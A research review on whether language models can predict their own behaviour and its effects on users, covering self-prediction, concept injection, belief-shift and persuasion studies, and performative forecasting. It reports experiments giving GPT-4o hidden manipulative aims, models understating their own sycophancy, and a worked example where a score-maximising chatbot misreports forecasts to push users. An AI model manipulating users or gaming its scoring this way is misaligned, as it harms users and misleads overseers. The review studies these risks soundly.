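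The table gives the average correlations across all nine evaluations.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's estimate about itself, after it sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its estimate about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
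| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' estimates did not get worse when the question no longer referred to the model itself, which suggests that they had no useful self-knowledge. A lack of differences between models does not fully explain this result. On knowledge tests, the models mostly found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, but in tests of whether AI agents follow policies, the figure was as high as 97%. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying how their own behaviour differed from that of other models.

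Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. For harmful behaviours, they estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent. Llama-3.3-70B estimated that it would never give in to pushback on any subject.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reached a similar result by having Llama and Qwen models explain each other's behaviour. Models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour, and a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's better than Llama could. In one other pair, a model did have an advantage in explaining itself on one task, but general capability seemed to matter at least as much as being the model in question.

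Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, changed details of real prompts and measured whether the model's behaviour changed. Predictions of a model's own effects also need this kind of comparison. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

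Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict, yes or no, whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved substantially, even on new kinds of prompts. The researchers don't claim that the models do this by introspection, and the improvement alone couldn't show it, because a model might learn which kinds of edit tend to matter. The skill would be useful even without introspection. A chatbot could, for example, predict how its comments on a eulogy would change if the user were a copy editor.

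### Habits that training puts in

A general theory of how assistants behave would not predict a model's unusual habits. Song and colleagues recount that Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to behave in specific ways, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe what they did, for instance by stating "The code I write is insecure". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, mention a similar result for models trained to make risky decisions, and note that the models had no explicit training in describing themselves.

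A model that was trained on insecure code and reports that it writes insecure code knows something about its own behaviour, but this knowledge may not be privileged. Binder and colleagues don't count a fact as introspective if a stronger model with the same training data would report it too, and anyone who read thousands of examples of insecure code could conclude that a model trained on them would write it. Such reports are useful to overseers either way, because a model might reveal a habit that its developers instilled by accident.

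A model may be able to describe its own habit but unable to predict the habit's effect on people. Suppose developers trained a model to steer users into saying a particular word. The model might correctly report that it does this, yet be unable to predict how often users say the word or which of two hints works better. To test whether it can, a researcher would ask it to estimate the success rate of each hint and then try the hints on people.

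*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a case that is harder to explain as inference from visible evidence. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of the options, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, general knowledge of assistants couldn't have supplied them. But the models may be reporting facts about themselves that they stored during training, rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them.

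Developers could also train a model on records of its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that this can improve the model's predictions of that behaviour, but the gains don't transfer broadly to other behaviours. The training also changes the behaviour, so the model's predictions partly describe how it behaved before the training.

### Surface cues and injected thoughts

Some apparent introspection by a model comes from reading the text it has written. A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. One study found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looks like knowledge of its inner workings. Aoki and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers varied the style of the sentence requested. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature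 whatever the setting, and when asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low one. Another model that read the prompt and the sentence could guess the temperature equally well.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments that ask a model to predict labels derived from its own internal state. The labels tended to follow the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something immoral. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When the researchers created labels that didn't follow the meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

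*Concept injection* avoids this problem by changing the internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. To inject a thought about bread, he took the model's internal numbers while it processed the word "bread", subtracted the numbers for neutral text, and added the difference to the model's internal state during the conversation. He added nothing on control trials. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept correctly.

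The conversation doesn't indicate whether a trial includes an injection, so a model can answer reliably only by drawing on its internal state. Follow-up studies have reached different conclusions about how much a model can detect. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection on any of the 80 control trials. Qwen seems to register that something is unusual without identifying what it is. It detected 53.9% of injections made at the most favourable depth in the network, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any depth. When it named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time.

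*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability inside Gemma-3-27B and found that detecting an injection and naming what was injected rely on largely separate parts of the computation. The model couldn't tell injection trials from control trials after pretraining alone. Another model, whose intermediate versions are public, gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Chatbots may therefore be able to detect more than they ordinarily report, perhaps because developers train them to deny having thoughts.

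Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model strongly towards a concept but they did not directly alter its internal state. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. This suggests that models detect that their state is unusual, but not that someone has altered it.

Concept injection shows that a model's reports can depend on its present internal state, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict what it will write next. Suppose training has made a chatbot inclined to send draft A, the flattering one, to the woman who wants to resign. This inclination is part of how the model normally works, not something injected, so a mechanism that detects unusual internal states would miss it.

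*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on LessWrong, describes a game in which a model sees a multiple-choice question that it answered earlier, but not the answer it gave. The researchers tell the model that its answer was wrong and that it must pick a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to predict which answer it would give and choose another. In the control, the researchers instead tell the model that its earlier answer was lost. Several models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, and newer and larger models tended to do better.

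But a model could also change its answer more often because its choices became more random, and choices did become more random in two of the four models that could be checked. The researchers suspect that all but one of the models may have been compensating for an inability to anticipate their own answers. The game is still a good way to study models' predictions of their own effects, because it tests whether a model can use a self-prediction without asking it to state one.

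### From the self-model to the predicted reaction

An error about one's own behaviour doesn't always spoil the forecast of someone else's reaction. Suppose a developer asks a model what proportion of users like the woman with the bad manager will resign after talking to it. If the model sends either draft A or draft B, the true proportion is

P(resign) = P(A) × P(resign | A) + P(B) × P(resign | B).

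The model has to replace P(A), the probability that it sends draft A, with its own estimate P̂(A). If it has the users' reactions exactly right, the error in its forecast is

[P̂(A) − P(A)] × [P(resign | A) − P(resign | B)].

The first bracket is the error in the model's prediction of its own behaviour, and the second is the difference between the drafts' effects. In the invented example from earlier, 70% of users resign after draft A and 65% after draft B. If the model predicts that it will flatter 10% of such users but actually flatters 60%, it will forecast 65.5% resignations when the true figure is 68%. Its prediction of its own behaviour is off by 50 points, but its resignation forecast is off by only 2.5 points because the drafts' effects are so similar. That is still 250 unforeseen resignations among 10,000 users.

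Now suppose the developer asks what share of users will thank the model warmly, and that 90% do so after draft A and 50% after draft B. The same mistake about itself produces a forecast of 54% when the truth is 74%. A model's self-knowledge therefore matters most when the outcome depends heavily on its choice of words. Models also tend to understate their own harmful behaviour, which leads them to understate its effects. For example, a model that underestimates how often it flatters people will underestimate how much its flattery affects them.

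A model's errors in predicting its own behaviour can build up over a long conversation, because a wrong prediction of its next message also makes its prediction of the user's reply less accurate.

If a model's drafts are already written, forecasting their effect on a user doesn't require predicting what the model will write. The model's privileged access to its own behaviour is then irrelevant, and another model with the same information about the user could make the forecast instead.

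A model also doesn't need privileged access to predict its own behaviour if it behaves much as other assistants do. In the sycophancy evaluation in *Strangers to Themselves*, the average behaviour of other models correlated at 0.67 with that of the model being tested. A model that knows how assistants generally respond to pushback, and knows that it is an assistant, can therefore predict a good deal about where it will give in. For one of the policy-following evaluations, the same correlation was −0.09, so knowing how assistants generally behave would not help there. Nor would it reveal that training had accidentally made a new model far more flattering than its competitors, and that is the case a developer would most need to foresee. The developer would do better to run the model on a few hundred conversations and count how often it sends a flattering reply.

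## How accurately models predict people's reactions

A developer may know how often a chatbot sends draft A, the flattering answer to the woman who wants to resign, without knowing how that answer affects the people who read it. Researchers have tested how well models predict a user's next message, how far a conversation changes someone's opinion, and the average results of experiments with many people. Models predict these averages much better than they predict individual people's reactions.

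### The user's next message

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 11 models whose weights anyone can download: eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. The procedure, which they call *user-turn generation*, runs as follows:

1. The model answers a question, such as a maths problem.
2. The researchers add a marker that opens the user's turn after this answer.
3. The same model continues from there and so writes the user's next message.
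4. Another model judges whether the message is a *genuine follow-up*, meaning that it reacts to something specific in the conversation.

Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term *interaction awareness* for the degree to which a model can write user messages that react to the assistant. For example, GLM-4.7 wrote two cover letters for a job at Google and then, writing as the user, asked itself to shorten the concise one further. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 90% of the time.

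At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, the models very rarely produced genuine follow-ups. On 1,319 school maths problems, no model produced them more than 1.4% of the time, and five of the eight Qwen models never did. The main exceptions were on difficult science questions, where the two gpt-oss models produced them 17–21% of the time and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 13%.

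Larger models were no better at producing genuine follow-ups. Accuracy on the maths problems rose from about 42% for the smallest Qwen model to 97% for the largest, but the rate of genuine follow-ups never rose above 1%.

At temperature 1, a model samples tokens in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, so less likely continuations also appear. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model then rose from 0% to 22% on maths and from 1.5% to 36% on the science questions. It already gave sensible user reactions some probability, but other continuations were more probable. Larger models still weren't consistently better, since the smallest Qwen model scored 16% on the science questions and the largest scored 12%. One gpt-oss model stayed at 0.1% on maths.

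### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar format

A low score could mean that a model lacks information about how people react, or that it has had little training in writing the user's side of a conversation.

The models' wrong outputs look like failures to write as a user at all. In 78.5% of cases the Qwen models repeated the original question. The gpt-oss models mostly copied or paraphrased the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 most often went on planning an answer as if it were still the assistant. Real users rarely do any of these things. The test could be unfair in one respect, because a person who gets the right answer to a maths problem may simply ask the next question, and the judge would count that as a failure. But the models hardly ever did this.

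In one control experiment, researchers cut off roughly the last quarter of the assistant's answer. GLM-4.7's rate of genuine follow-ups on maths rose from 1% to 55%, and the larger gpt-oss model's rose from 0% to 24%. A typical message was "Complete your answer." These two models can evidently react to an answer when it is obvious what a user would say, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at 0%.

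Two other results suggest that the models know more than the basic test shows. When the researchers gave the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model real conversations about health, it wrote genuine follow-ups 37% of the time, compared with 2% or less on the benchmark questions. They also trained this model on about 5,000 examples of multi-turn conversations, all built from 200 maths problems. Its rate on the science and instruction-following questions rose to between 46% and 48%. The training targeted only the assistant's turns and contained only maths, so it can't have taught the model much about how people respond to an answer about chemistry. More likely, it made the model readier to use what it already knew. (It also lowered the model's maths accuracy from 63% to 40%. A version trained with reinforcement learning kept its accuracy but gained much less.)

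The format probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Qwen models share one and still ranged from 0% to 13% on the science questions. Shekkizhar and colleagues respond that their test is meant to reveal whether training has left a model unused to follow-ups. That is a reasonable defense of the test as a measure of what a model does by default, but a weaker defense of it as a measure of whether the model could predict a user's reaction when asked.

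The test also doesn't measure accuracy. A follow-up counts as genuine if it reacts to the answer, even if no real user would have sent it. Measuring accuracy requires a record of how real people responded.

### How far a conversation changes someone's opinion

The PUPPET dataset, from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,035 people in the US and Britain who talked to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even if the investments are risky. *Belief shift* is the change in that rating.

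GPT-4o received one of six sets of instructions at random. Four sets included a hidden aim and a list of manipulative tactics. The aim was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. For each type of aim, GPT-4o either tailored its messages to a profile of the user or kept them generic. Under the other two sets, it gave neutral advice, with or without the profile.

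People's ratings moved up or down by about 15.7 points on average, and the shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. The harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief.

Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the statement, the first rating and the whole conversation. The table compares the predicted shifts with the actual ones.

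| Forecaster | Correlation | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

Shen and colleagues call this a moderate ability to predict belief shift. All four correlations are far above what chance would produce, but the forecasts would be of little practical use. Even GPT-4o's predictions, with a correlation of 0.46, accounted for only about 21% of the variation between people (the square of the correlation).

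The errors point the same way. Someone who knew only the average shift, and predicted it for everybody, would have a root-mean-square error equal to the standard deviation, about 22 points. With a correlation of 0.46, the lowest error a forecaster could reach is

22.4 × √(1 − 0.46²) ≈ 19.9.

GPT-4o's error was 20.0 points, which was nearly as low as its correlation allowed but only about two points better than the constant guess. If it predicts that a user will move up by 10 points, it would not be surprising if she moved up by 30 or down by 10. Llama's correlation was almost as high, but its error was barely better than the constant guess because it often got the size of the shift wrong.

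An even simpler forecast is that nobody will change their mind. Its mean absolute error is the average size of the shifts, 15.7 points. GPT-4o's error was 1.4 points lower, DeepSeek's was about the same, and Gemini's and Llama's were slightly higher.

The correlations may also overstate the models' skill, because the forecasters saw the first rating. A person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, so the first rating alone predicts part of the shift. Garg proposes this sort of baseline for probes. Shen and colleagues don't report how well the first rating predicts the shift by itself, so it is unclear how much the models learned from people's conversations with GPT-4o.

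A positive bias in the table means that a model expected people to end up agreeing with the statement more than they did. Gemini and Llama overestimated agreement, GPT-4o slightly underestimated it, and DeepSeek's bias was too small to distinguish from zero. All these biases are small compared with the errors about individual people, so subtracting a constant to remove them would hardly improve the forecasts.

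### Profiles and manipulation detectors

Giving the forecasters each participant's age, income, personality scores, moral values and life goals barely improved their predictions. GPT-4o's correlation fell very slightly, Gemini's and Llama's hardly changed, and only DeepSeek's rose noticeably, from 0.38 to 0.42. Perhaps the user's own messages had already revealed most of what mattered. If a user writes that she lost her savings in a bad investment, a forecaster learns more about her view of risk from that than from her conscientiousness score.

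Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing methods of detecting manipulation could predict how far people's beliefs would shift. They had GPT-4o score every conversation using the prompts from four of these methods, which check for features such as untruthfulness and manipulative tactics. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

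The comparison isn't quite fair to the detectors, because they didn't see the first rating and the researchers compared their scores with the size of the shift, while the forecasts also covered its direction. But the result makes sense, because a user may ignore a clumsy attempt to frighten her into buying something, even though it is manipulative, and a mild suggestion that a detector wouldn't flag can change her mind.

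The forecasts were most accurate when GPT-4o had a harmful aim and a profile of the user, with a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o's own forecasts. With a prosocial aim and a profile, the four models' correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suspect that people's reactions are easier to predict when the persuasion is more blatant. The evidence is only suggestive, because the size of the errors didn't differ reliably between conditions for three of the four models. If they are right, models will have the most trouble predicting the subtle influence of well-meant advice.

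### Why this is only partly a test of own-effect prediction

The forecasters in PUPPET had an easier task than a chatbot deciding what to say, because they read the finished conversation, including the user's replies. A reply such as "I hadn't thought of that" already shows part of the user's reaction. A chatbot choosing its first message would have to predict those replies and its own later messages.

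GPT-4o was the only model judging its own conversations, and it had the highest correlation. This is weak evidence that it had privileged access to something about them, because its lead over Llama was 0.024 and, with about 1,000 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.05. The prompt also referred only to "an AI assistant", so GPT-4o was not told that it had written the messages. It was therefore in the same position as the model that predicts the effect of draft A from an unlabelled transcript.

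A proper test of whether models predict their own effects better than another model's would need conversations by at least two models, with each model forecasting the effects of both. Shen and colleagues repeated the conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot and 115 new people, whose opinions moved about as far as those of the earlier participants. This shows that the amount of influence wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether Gemini could predict its own influence.

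PUPPET measures opinions immediately after the conversation, so a forecast that matches the second rating could still be wrong about what the person believes a week later. Its four forecasters date from 2024 and 2025.

### Which arguments change minds

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tests whether eight models can predict which replies change people's views on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. When a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers paired 3,016 replies that won a delta with 3,016 replies to the same posts that didn't, and asked each model, one reply at a time, whether the reply would change the poster's view.

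They scored the models with Cohen's κ (kappa), a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Half of the replies had succeeded, so κ converts easily into accuracy:

accuracy = (1 + κ) / 2.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had a κ of 0.178, which means it was right 58.9% of the time. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

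These figures come from a version of the task in which the model played the poster and judged whether a reply had changed "its" view. In another version, the model predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, which is closer to predicting its own effect on someone. All eight models were more sceptical in that version and missed many of the replies that had changed the poster's view.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's judgments changed the most between roles. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that it judged about 80% of the replies persuasive when answering as the poster, but only about 20% when answering as an observer. In fact, 50% were persuasive, and the model was about equally accurate in both roles. An overseer who asked this model how often an argument works could get almost opposite answers depending on the wording of the request.

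People and models also responded to different features of the replies. Both favoured long replies with links to evidence, but replies with new material persuaded people more often, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post's vocabulary. Models also gave less weight to emotion. Replies that relied on emotional appeals alone persuaded 42% of the human posters, while models playing the poster accepted 24% of these replies on average. This result rests on about 60 replies. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so a majority vote among several models would probably repeat their shared mistakes.

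Some of the disagreement comes from the data. A poster might be persuaded later in the discussion, or only partly, and the reply would still count as a failure. The models also knew nothing about the poster apart from the post. Other Reddit users might do badly at the same guess, so we can't infer from the 58.9% figure how far GPT-5.5 falls short of a perceptive human. The figure does show that GPT-5.5's guesses about how a particular reader will react to a particular argument are not very reliable.

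### Simulated listeners

Researchers and developers sometimes have a language model play the user and observe how it reacts. Zeng and colleagues' assistant checks its drafts in a similar way. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the simulated user's reactions match those of real users.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with real people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" and asked them to rate the claim again after each of its messages. GPT-5 persuaded people on average, but about half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then went part of the way back.

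The researchers then replaced the people with language models that each played a person with a given starting belief. They compared GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader that stated in every message that the claim was true, or that it was false. The naive persuader shifted the simulated listeners' beliefs more. In one conversation about internet censorship, a listener's belief stayed at about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, through four of GPT-5's messages. When the naive persuader repeated its one sentence instead, the belief rose to 0.92.

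Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener that stores its beliefs as a network of probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule. Its beliefs changed less in response to the naive persuader than to GPT-5. When they ranked the naive persuader against five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, it came first or second with the ordinary simulated listeners and last with the new one. They didn't test the naive persuader on people, but it seems unlikely to persuade them better than nearly every leading model. A developer who trained a chatbot to persuade the ordinary listeners might teach it to repeat itself.

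People's reactions are hard to predict partly because people differ for reasons that no forecaster can see. In a small test with 76 people and one claim, Moore and colleagues predicted each person's final beliefs using either simulated listeners or the simplest human stand-in, another participant who had started with similar beliefs. The simulations had average errors of 0.143 to 0.145, and the human stand-in had an average error of 0.151. The differences are too small to rank the methods, but the similar errors suggest that no forecaster who knows only someone's starting beliefs will predict their exact shift well.

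### Predicting experiments

Models are much better at predicting average reactions. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked the models to predict the size of each effect. She scored them only on results published after their training data ended and gave them no web access, so they could hardly have looked up the answers.

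The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If monthly incomes in a study had a standard deviation of $1,000, that would be an error of $53. To compare forecasts, Vivalt averaged the squared errors:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
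| No effect | 0.040 |

Astra's predictions cut squared error by nearly half compared with always predicting no effect. In PUPPET, GPT-4o's predictions cut it by about a fifth compared with always predicting the average shift. The true gap between the two models is probably larger, because the published results contain random error that no forecast could predict. After Vivalt corrected for this where she could, Astra's reduction was about 60%.

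The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For each effect, they gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. The ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. A few papers with large errors account for much of the total error, and Vivalt could match only a minority of the models' original questions to a published result. She tried to rule out prior exposure to the findings by checking suspiciously accurate forecasts and dropping each paper in turn.

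*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarises evidence that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. It also notes weaknesses on sensitive subjects such as gender and ethnicity.

Training on data about people also makes predictions more accurate. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before training.

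But a model can imitate people's answers convincingly and still be wrong about what changes them, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states in its title. Suppose real people rate a policy at 50 on average without a message and at 53 after reading it. A simulation that gives an average of 50 both times, with a realistic spread of answers, would closely match the real answers but miss the message's entire effect. This objection applies to Kolluri and colleagues' 26%, which measures the match between answers, but not to Vivalt's results, because she scored the predicted effects themselves.

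### Averages and individuals

Vivalt's results don't conflict with PUPPET. Write the belief shift of person *i* as

Δᵢ = τ + eᵢ,

where τ is the average shift and eᵢ is whatever makes this person differ from the average. Predicting Δᵢ requires knowledge of both. In an experiment with 1,000 people and a spread of 22 points, the individual differences mostly cancel out, leaving a random error of about 22/√1,000, or 0.7 points, in the average. A model can therefore be right about τ while knowing next to nothing about eᵢ.

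This is encouraging for models' ability to predict their own effects, because the average effect in an experiment is the same kind of difference as the one between the effects of draft A and draft B. A model might be able to predict that, among 10,000 users who want to resign, draft A would lead to a few hundred more resignations than draft B, even though it couldn't predict which users would resign because of draft A.

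The accuracy Vivalt found may not carry over to such a case. Her models read detailed plans and did better with longer ones. The treatments were usually interventions such as economic programmes, which have been studied for decades, and none was the model's own advice. Two polite answers to a question about a bad manager differ more subtly, and little published research compares such answers.

### Persuading without predicting

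Language models have become very good at changing people's minds. Older models were roughly as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference.

Recent AI systems have been more persuasive than expert humans in some experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed political issues by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them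 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

The evidence suggests that the AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more and faster, rather than because they had a better sense of what each person wanted to hear. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against the unrestricted AI. If the AI's advantage had come from understanding its listeners better, it should have kept some of that advantage in shorter messages.

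Some invented numbers show how volume can replace insight. Suppose that any one argument has a 5% chance of convincing a given reader, and that the persuader has no idea which argument will work on whom. A debater who has time for 4 arguments convinces

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

of readers, and an AI that makes 20 arguments convinces

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The AI is more than three times as persuasive as the debater but has no more information about its readers, so it could only guess which of them would be convinced.

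The two abilities also depend on different parts of the equation for belief shift. A persuader succeeds by raising τ, the average shift, while a forecaster's correlation depends on eᵢ, the differences between people. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points on average, with large random variation, its best forecast is 10 points for everybody. That forecast is correct on average but has no correlation with who moves more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI beat the human persuaders on all 10 issues and in nearly every group of listeners examined, and a method that works so broadly doesn't require much knowledge of individual listeners.

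A model may also have a writing skill that it can't use when asked for a judgement. Its training data contains a vast number of successful arguments, and it can produce similar ones automatically. The models in the ChangeMyView study underrated emotional appeals when they judged other people's arguments, but a model that does this might still write a moving appeal.

These results don't rule out that persuasive models make predictions about their listeners. The restricted AI matched some of the world's best debaters with equally short messages, so it must have chosen its words well, and an implicit sense of the audience may have helped. GPT-4o in PUPPET both influenced people and predicted their shifts somewhat better than chance. To test whether prediction contributes to persuasion, researchers could have a model rank several of its drafts by predicted persuasiveness, then show each draft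 to a random group of people. If the drafts all worked well but the ranking was no better than chance, the model would be persuading people without being able to predict which of its messages worked best.

A model's poor forecasts of people's reactions are no evidence that it has little influence on them. If a developer asked a chatbot how much it would change its users' opinions and got a wrong or low estimate, the developer would still need to measure those opinions before and after users talked to it.

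## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

The participants in PUPPET never saw the models' forecasts of their opinions, so the forecasts couldn't affect them. In ordinary use, a chatbot's judgement of a user often reaches her. The chatbot may tell her how likely she is to succeed at something, or give her more cautious advice because it expects her to fail. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts.

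Acting on a prediction can make it false or make it true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a program predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, the staff may arrange extra care that keeps her at home, and the prediction turns out false. If it predicts that a patient will die, his doctors may withdraw the treatment that would have saved him, and the prediction comes true.

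### Can a public forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast people took seriously would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, responded by showing that a public forecast can change what happens and still be right (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

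Write R(p) for the outcome that follows if the forecaster announces p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The forecast is self-consistent if

R(p) = p.

Mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point*. At least one exists if R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. We can see why by plotting R in a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve starts on the left edge, where it can't be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it can't be above it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

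If R does jump, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. A forecast of 80% therefore leads to no outbreak, a forecast of 30% leads to one, and no probability is correct.

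Boeken and colleagues' solution is a *conditional* forecast, which predicts few cases with distancing and many without. This is correct whatever the officials do, but it works only if the forecaster conditions on every variable through which the forecast affects the outcome. A forecast about a chatbot's user may affect the outcome by changing her confidence, which is much harder to observe than a public health order.

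There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers are more likely to withdraw their money if they expect a run, and in this example forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. A forecaster could honestly announce any of the three, but the bank's customers would presumably prefer 10%.

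### A worked example

Suppose the woman with the bad manager decides to stay in her job until she has another offer. She asks the chatbot how likely she is to keep to this plan, and it announces a probability p. A confident forecast encourages her, so the true probability becomes

q = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Suppose she keeps to the plan with probability 0.3 if the chatbot tells her that she has no chance, and 0.8 if it tells her that she is certain to succeed. If the probability rises linearly with the forecast p, it equals 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecast is exactly right when p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so the chatbot should announce 60%.

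Now suppose a developer scores the chatbot by its squared error. Let Y be 1 if she keeps to the plan and 0 if she doesn't, so that the error is (Y − p)². She keeps to it with probability q, so the expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Putting in q = 0.3 + 0.5p gives

0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p − p² + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The expected error falls steadily as p rises, so the chatbot gets its best score by announcing 1. It tells her she is certain to keep to the plan, although the true probability is only 0.8. Its expected error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 0.6.

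A false forecast beats a true one because squared error has two parts, which Boeken and colleagues write out:

expected squared error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the squared gap between the announced probability and the true one. The second is how unpredictable the outcome is, which is largest when q is one half. The honest forecast has no gap, but the outcome is hard to predict, so the error is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Announcing 1 creates a gap of 0.2 but makes her behaviour more predictable, so the error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. A forecaster chosen for its score can therefore gain by influencing people, even when it has to misreport to do so.

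In this case the exaggeration might even do her good, since it makes her more likely to keep to her plan, but that depends on the numbers. For a slightly less determined user, with q = 0.2 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.4 and the expected error is 0.2 + 0.1p. The chatbot now scores best by announcing 0, which cuts her chance of keeping to the plan from 40% to 20%. The score rewards pushing each user towards whichever extreme she is already nearer, whether or not she wants that.

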